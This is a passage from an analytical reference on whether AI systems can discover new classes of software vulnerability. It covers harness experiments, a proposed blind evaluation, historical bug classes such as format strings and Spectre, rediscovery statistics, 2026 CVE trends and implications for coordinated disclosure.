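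Provos's two examples also show that "without steering" needs qualification. Using Opus 4.6, the harness found a flaw in a media framework, but a complete proof required some guidance from him. In another library, it found an 18-year-old integer truncation, in which a program stores a number in a space too small for it, with the open-weight model GLM 5.1 doing the work from start to finish. He then analysed the flaw by hand with a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to establish how serious it was. Because he did this after the discovery, the second example fits the narrower meaning fairly well.

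Provos's conclusion about harnesses is plausible, but his evidence for it is mixed. When he changed to GLM 5.1 he kept the harness the same, but he also changed the target, so the runs don't isolate what the model contributed. A smaller model he tried couldn't operate the harness at all. He accepts that a model must meet a minimum quality, and argues that models anyone can download now exceed it.

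His costs are useful for planning a proper experiment. One investigation of a medium-sized program used about 10 million tokens and cost around $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. Five runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens each, at a price close to Sonnet's.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has carried it out. It would test whether an AI system can discover a class of vulnerability missing from the public record, and how much the result depends on the operator.

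The organisers would begin with classes that researchers have discovered but not yet published. Discoveries often stay unpublished for a while because researchers commonly give vendors 90 days to prepare fixes, and often save a result for a conference. Each researcher would give the organisers a sealed description and publish its cryptographic fingerprint. Vendors would hear about the flaws at the usual time, so the experiment wouldn't leave anyone exposed for longer. Four classes would be enough for a first attempt. Collecting them might take years, so the organisers would have good reason to use an open-weight model, which they can keep unchanged.

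For each class, the organisers would set up six programs in a laboratory. Three unrelated programs would contain a vulnerability of that class and the other three would not, because a list of only faulty programs would be a hint. All groups would use the same model and the same harness, and the harness would be written by people who had not seen the sealed descriptions.

There would be three groups of operators:

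- Experts would know the relevant field well but not the sealed class.
- Generalists would be competent programmers with no background in that field.
- In the last group nobody would operate the system. It would start with a fixed instruction and run until its budget was gone.

Each of the first two groups would have ten people, and each person would attempt all four classes, making 40 attempts per group. The unattended system would also make 40. Every attempt would have the same limits on tokens, computing time and hours of human work, and the organisers would record everything an operator typed. At Provos's price of $150 per program, the model would cost about $36,000 per group. The experts' time would probably cost more.

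With forty attempts per group, there would be roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as 5% versus 30% in success rates. If the unattended system failed all forty attempts, its true success rate would probably be below about 7%. In practice, the results would be somewhat less precise because attempts on the same class are not fully independent, since a class may be easy for everyone or too hard for anyone.

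At the end of an attempt, the operator or the system would submit at most three ideas. Each would need a written explanation of the cause and proof in at least two unrelated programs. Without the limit of three, a system could submit a thousand guesses and leave the judges to discover the class.

Two specialists would judge each submission separately without knowing which group produced it. An editor would first rewrite all the submissions in the same style, since a model's prose might reveal its source. The organisers would also mix in some old ideas and some correct descriptions written by people, to measure how often the judges make mistakes. *SoK* provides a small precedent for blind judging. One group of AI agents argued for higher autonomy ratings and another for lower ones. A separate agent received their proposals without names and in random order, then accepted 34 and rejected 30.

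If the unattended system did about as well as the experts, that would be strong evidence for unaided discovery in the narrower sense. If experts did much better than generalists, knowledge of the field would be the likely reason, because both groups would have the same model, harness and time. The recordings could then show what the experts did differently. They might have asked better questions, or just recognised good answers.

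Testing a claim in the wider sense requires another group, in which the system receives only a goal and a budget and must build its own harness. A group of experts working the same number of hours without AI would also be useful. Kettle believes that neither he nor his system would have found Shared-Parser Confusion alone, and only a comparison of this kind can test that belief.

A weakness of the design, which more money wouldn't remove, is that every sealed class would be one that a person had already found. AI systems may be better or worse at finding classes that people overlook, so the judges should also examine submissions that match none of the sealed descriptions. If one of these had a single cause, worked in unrelated programs and had no precedent that a specialist could find, it would be a better result than any rediscovery.

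## How rare are new bug classes, and would AI make them common?

Nobody keeps a reliable count of new bug classes. Neither additions to MITRE's catalogue nor PortSwigger's yearly list of new web hacking techniques measures how often people discover new classes.

### Counting classes

MITRE's catalogue added request smuggling in 2006 and held 839 software weaknesses by 2021. That is roughly 56 additions a year, but most were old mistakes that MITRE had only just documented. For example, a study for the US Air Force had described buffer overflows in 1972. MITRE also began including hardware weaknesses in 2020, which added entries without any new discoveries.

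The dates are also misleading, because MITRE can add entries years after researchers find the flaws. Researchers found the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown in 2017. MITRE wrote one broad entry covering them in 2018 and four narrower ones in 2024. For these flaws, a count of additions would show no new classes in 2017, one in 2018 and four in 2024.

PortSwigger's annual list always has ten places, so its length doesn't show how many new classes appeared that year. It covers only published web research, and it ranks techniques rather than bug classes. The top three for 2024 were Tsai's attacks on Apache, a new way of carrying out SQL injection, and a new form of request smuggling. All three are good research, but Tsai's work concerned one product, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and request smuggling dates from 2005.

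Public lists also omit the vulnerabilities that governments and exploit sellers keep secret. The best evidence about these comes from RAND, an American research institute, which obtained 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities from a private research group. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) treats the group as a stand-in for a government. Its collection covered 2002 to 2016 and consisted mostly of familiar types, including 58 heap overflows, 40 stack overflows and 20 race conditions. The collection doesn't seem to contain many new classes, although whoever sorted the exploits may have put an unusual one under the nearest label.

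Major classes seem to appear a few times a decade at most. That is an impression from the history, not a measurement.

### Format strings, explained ten years too early

Programs written in C often print text from a template. Codes in the template can make the printing function read values from memory, and one makes it write to memory. If a careless programmer passes a visitor's text to the function as the template, the visitor can read or change the program's memory. The safe version differs by a few characters.

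Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin, who invented fuzzing, encountered this mistake in a study published in 1990. Random input crashed a Unix command shell because an error message used part of the input as a template. They were studying reliability and reported the crash as a reliability problem.

In September 1999 Tymm Twillman reported that an attacker could exploit the same mistake in a file server called ProFTPD. The subject drew wide attention in June 2000, when researchers published attacks that gave a stranger full control of machines running another file server, WU-FTPD. Over the next few months people found format-string bugs in many unrelated programs. A programmer with the source code could have found many of them with a text search.

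### Spectre and Meltdown, found several times in one year

Since the mid-1990s, processors have run instructions before they finish checking whether those instructions are allowed, and Meltdown exploits this. Spectre makes the processor mispredict what another program will do next, which causes that program to leak its secrets through the cache.

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported Meltdown and Spectre to chip makers in June 2017. Separate teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus also found Meltdown independently, and Paul Kocher and his collaborators independently found Spectre. Another researcher, Anders Fogh, published an unsuccessful attempt at something close to Meltdown that July.

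Nobody reported these flaws for two decades, and then several groups found them within months. The groups could all build on years of research into extracting secrets by timing a processor's cache.

### Were the ideas hard, or did few people look?

Format string bugs probably went unrecognized as a class because few people looked for them. The mistake was easy to see and explain, and an account of one instance had been in print for about ten years. Spectre and Meltdown were much harder to find because few people understood processors well enough to look. Still, several teams found them once the groundwork existed, so no single person's inspiration was essential. These examples are a biased sample, though, because the classes that nobody has found yet may be the ones that need a very difficult idea.

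On balance, a shortage of attention seems to explain more of the rarity of new bug classes than a shortage of ideas does, at least for software. But people also have to ask the right question. Miller's group knew about the crash and its cause but weren't asking what an attacker could do with it.

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, thinks that both good engineering and "a scarcity of elite attention" have protected software (*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, 2026). The best exploit developers learned the details of font rendering because that helped them break into browsers, but they didn't bother with printers, routers or the systems of a regional hospital chain. In his forecast, agents make attention abundant, so attackers can target everything.

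He also considers the task ideal for language models because they have been trained on every documented bug class, never get bored, and can test whether an exploit works.

One of Ptacek's examples comes close to being about a new bug class. About a dozen years ago, somebody noticed that Rails, a framework for building websites, accepted input in a format that could create arbitrary objects inside the program, which an attacker could use to run code. Ptacek thinks a current model already understands all this and only needs to be prompted. But current models could learn from a dozen years of writing about that discovery, so the example doesn't show that a model could have made it first.

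Ptacek reports an objection from the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, who expects agents to find zero-days in everything, but as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques, the researcher said, have never been documented. Ptacek accepts that this leaves work for people at the very top of the field, but doubts that it matters much in practice, because the most damaging vulnerabilities he found tended to be boring. If the researcher is right, individual vulnerabilities will become easy to find while new classes may stay rare.

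Practitioners reacted differently to the forecast. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, thinks Ptacek is right but has left out another major change. The Reformed Analyst, in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked*, calls the argument incomplete, partly because of how security teams work.

Kettle advises manual researchers to pick topics that are hard to evaluate automatically. Like Ptacek, he expects automation to go where testing is easy. Such topics may protect researchers only temporarily, because whoever opens one up may make it easy for everyone else's agents. Testing a busy website for desync was risky until Kettle published a safer check in 2019, which later helped other people automate the search.

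### How long does a secret last?

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher gives the vendor time to fix a flaw, commonly 90 days, before publishing it. *SoK* points out that this practice is based on the assumption that discovery is rare. If someone else is likely to find the flaw within those 90 days, keeping quiet leaves users exposed without their knowing it.

Ablon and her co-author used RAND's data to estimate that risk. They counted how many of the private group's zero-days other people had made public after a set interval, removed those from the stock and repeated the process. The yearly and quarterly figures are medians over all the intervals.

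| Interval | Share that others had found and published |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 1 year | 5.7% |
| 14 years | 40% |

If the yearly rate r stayed constant, the share found after n years would be:

```
1 - (1 - r)^n

r =  5.7%, n = 5:   1 - 0.943^5  =  25%
r = 17.1%, n = 5:   1 - 0.829^5  =  61%
```

The 17.1% assumes a hypothetical tripling and is not a forecast. Such a tripling would matter a lot to a spy agency that keeps a flaw for five years, but very little to a vendor with a 90-day deadline, for whom 0.87% would become 2.6%.

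The 25% is also uncertain. It may be too high, because a constant 5.7% a year would give 56% over 14 years, well above the 40% that RAND observed. But other RAND figures suggest it is too low. On RAND's survival curve, a quarter of the vulnerabilities are public within about a year and a half. The average lifetime was 6.9 years, and on the exponential curve that RAND used to calculate it, about half would be public after five years. Part of the gap is probably because the curve follows each vulnerability from its discovery, whereas the yearly rate describes a stock with many vulnerabilities that had already stayed secret for years.

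Other estimates are higher. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average shelf life of a zero-day closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's collection is small and perhaps unusual. RAND also measured how often a secret flaw becomes public, but critics of secrecy worry that an adversary will find the flaw and keep it secret too.

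AI could affect fresh discoveries much more than these averages suggest. People who run the same models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws at about the same time. According to *SoK*, Linux maintainers now ask people who find a bug with a language model to treat it as already public. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw in October 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. In CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*, Gal Elbaz of the security company Oligo discusses how AI is breaking the old disclosure rules, though his company has a commercial interest in the subject.

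All of these rates are for single vulnerabilities. They don't transfer to classes, for which no comparable estimate seems to exist. If a government has privately discovered a class with 20 instances, and each has an independent 5.7% chance of being found by someone else within a year, the chance that at least one is found is 69%, or 98% at the tripled rate. But the finder may fix that one bug without noticing the class, as almost happened with format strings. Once AI has made instances easy to find, the class stays secret only until someone generalises from one of them.

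When someone generalises from a bug to a class and publishes it, every instance is at risk at once. A new class is also hard to keep secret while vendors prepare fixes, because many of them have to work on it together and any one can reveal it. Chip makers and their partners kept Spectre and Meltdown secret for seven months, then published six days earlier than planned because outsiders had begun to work out the problem from changes to Linux.

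### What the public records showed in 2026

Lbath and colleagues looked for effects of AI in a decade of public records. The CVE list gained 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, which fits Ptacek's March forecast of a sudden change within months.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. Records that credit an AI system make up only about 4% of the increase (2,290 by the end of October 2026, against 268 in 2025), though many finders don't mention their tools. Six organisations that issue records, including Microsoft, Oracle and the Linux kernel project, accounted for two thirds of the increase. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for records from outsiders such as researchers and bounty programmes. Code owners may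 therefore have gained the most so far.

The new records were also more serious. From July to October 2026, 56% were rated critical or high, up from 46% in 2025.

The increase extended to every type of vulnerability, which looks like the result of more searching of the kind people already did. A newly discovered class should cause a sudden rise in one type while the others stay about the same, though a small class could easily go unnoticed in totals this large.

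The time to fix a flaw did not change noticeably. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the yearly median from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. However, none of these advisories credits an AI system, which limits what the sample can show about flaws found by AI. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed reports that name an AI finder in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for other outside reports.

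Attacks didn't come noticeably sooner either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among those listed within 90 days of their public record, the median delay has been two to five days in every year since 2022. Yet in demonstrations, models have written exploits from published fixes within hours. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with a larger workload, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that show up in the catalogues. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. So far, Ptacek's forecast has been more accurate about discovery than about attacks.

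### Will the supply of bugs run out?

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI systems have been through the existing code. Others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never end it. The disagreement is much older than language models. Ozment (2005) found two statistical models that fitted one system's history and implied that its pool of vulnerabilities was shrinking, but he didn't consider the result conclusive. *SoK* cites one study that found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

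The 2026 records show no sign of depletion. Monthly totals were still rising in October. In software where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, reports of serious bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. This doesn't refute the depletion argument, since a thorough clean-out would also begin with many old bugs being found. Depletion should show up later, as fewer discoveries for the same search effort.

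A sweep can only exhaust the classes that people know how to look for. When a new class appears, every product that passed the sweep has to go through another. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each year's sweep removes half the flaws in a large product, and each new class reveals another 40. In the long run, with a flaws added per year and a fraction f removed:

```
flaws left after each sweep = a × (1 - f) / f

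one new class every five years:  a =  8 on average, f = 0.5  ->   8 left on average
one new class every year:        a = 40,            f = 0.5  ->  40 left
```

People who expect the supply of flaws to run out are therefore assuming that new classes will stay rare and that programmers won't add flaws as fast as AI removes them. If AI makes new classes common, the number of flaws will level off well above zero, however cheap the sweeps become.

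### If new classes still need an expert throughout

In this case the number of specialists limits how fast new classes appear, and AI mainly speeds up the search for bugs of a new class after its discovery. People spent months finding format-string bugs in one program after another. Agents could now do much of the same work for a new class within days of the first good paper on it.

Defenders would face new classes about as often as before but would have less time to respond to each. Vendors would need to search their own code as soon as a class became public, and access to the source code would give them an advantage. Criminals would not need to invent anything, since they could read the published research and use agents to attack unpatched products. Secret classes would stay mostly with governments and companies that employ specialists. For researchers, original work would keep its value,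 but the follow-up work that has trained many newcomers would be worth much less.

### If an expert only has to build the harness

New classes would then come in bursts, one field at a time, as specialists released systems that others could run. Each burst might be short. Kettle's automatic loop, for example, added only a few small findings to those from his original 30,000 candidates.

People running the same harness would tend to find the same vulnerabilities, so collisions would be much more common than RAND's averages suggest, and a 90-day disclosure deadline would seem long. Releasing a harness would be a bit like publishing every vulnerability it would find. Its designer would therefore have a good reason to give vendors private access first, though small open-source projects would struggle to use that head start.

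Novice attackers could gain the most, because they could run an expert's search without understanding it. In the 2026 records that name a finder, 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit, which suggests that novices are already doing something similar with ordinary vulnerabilities. Specialists would spend more time choosing fields, designing oracles and reading strange results.

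### If nobody needs an expert

How quickly AI found new bug classes would depend on the price of computing and the number of people willing to pay it. Catalogues, scanners and training courses deal with bugs one class at a time, so they would fall behind if new classes appeared every month.

Defenders would do better with designs that work whatever the particular mistake is. For desync, Kettle recommends that front-end servers stop using HTTP/1.1 to talk to back-end servers and use HTTP/2 or later, where each message has a clear length. This removes the ambiguity that causes desync, so it also prevents forms that nobody has described. Programming languages that prevent memory errors offer similar protection. *SoK* reports that memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as more of its new code used these languages.

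If AI could find new bug classes, an attacker could discover one without hiring a specialist, but so could his rivals and victims. He would therefore have a reason to use it at once rather than keep it secret for years.

Researchers might not find enough people to act on their discoveries. AI systems and older automated tools have sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, and only 5% to 26% of those reports led to a fix. Most of them presumably described kinds of mistake that the maintainers already understood, but someone would first have to explain a new class to them.
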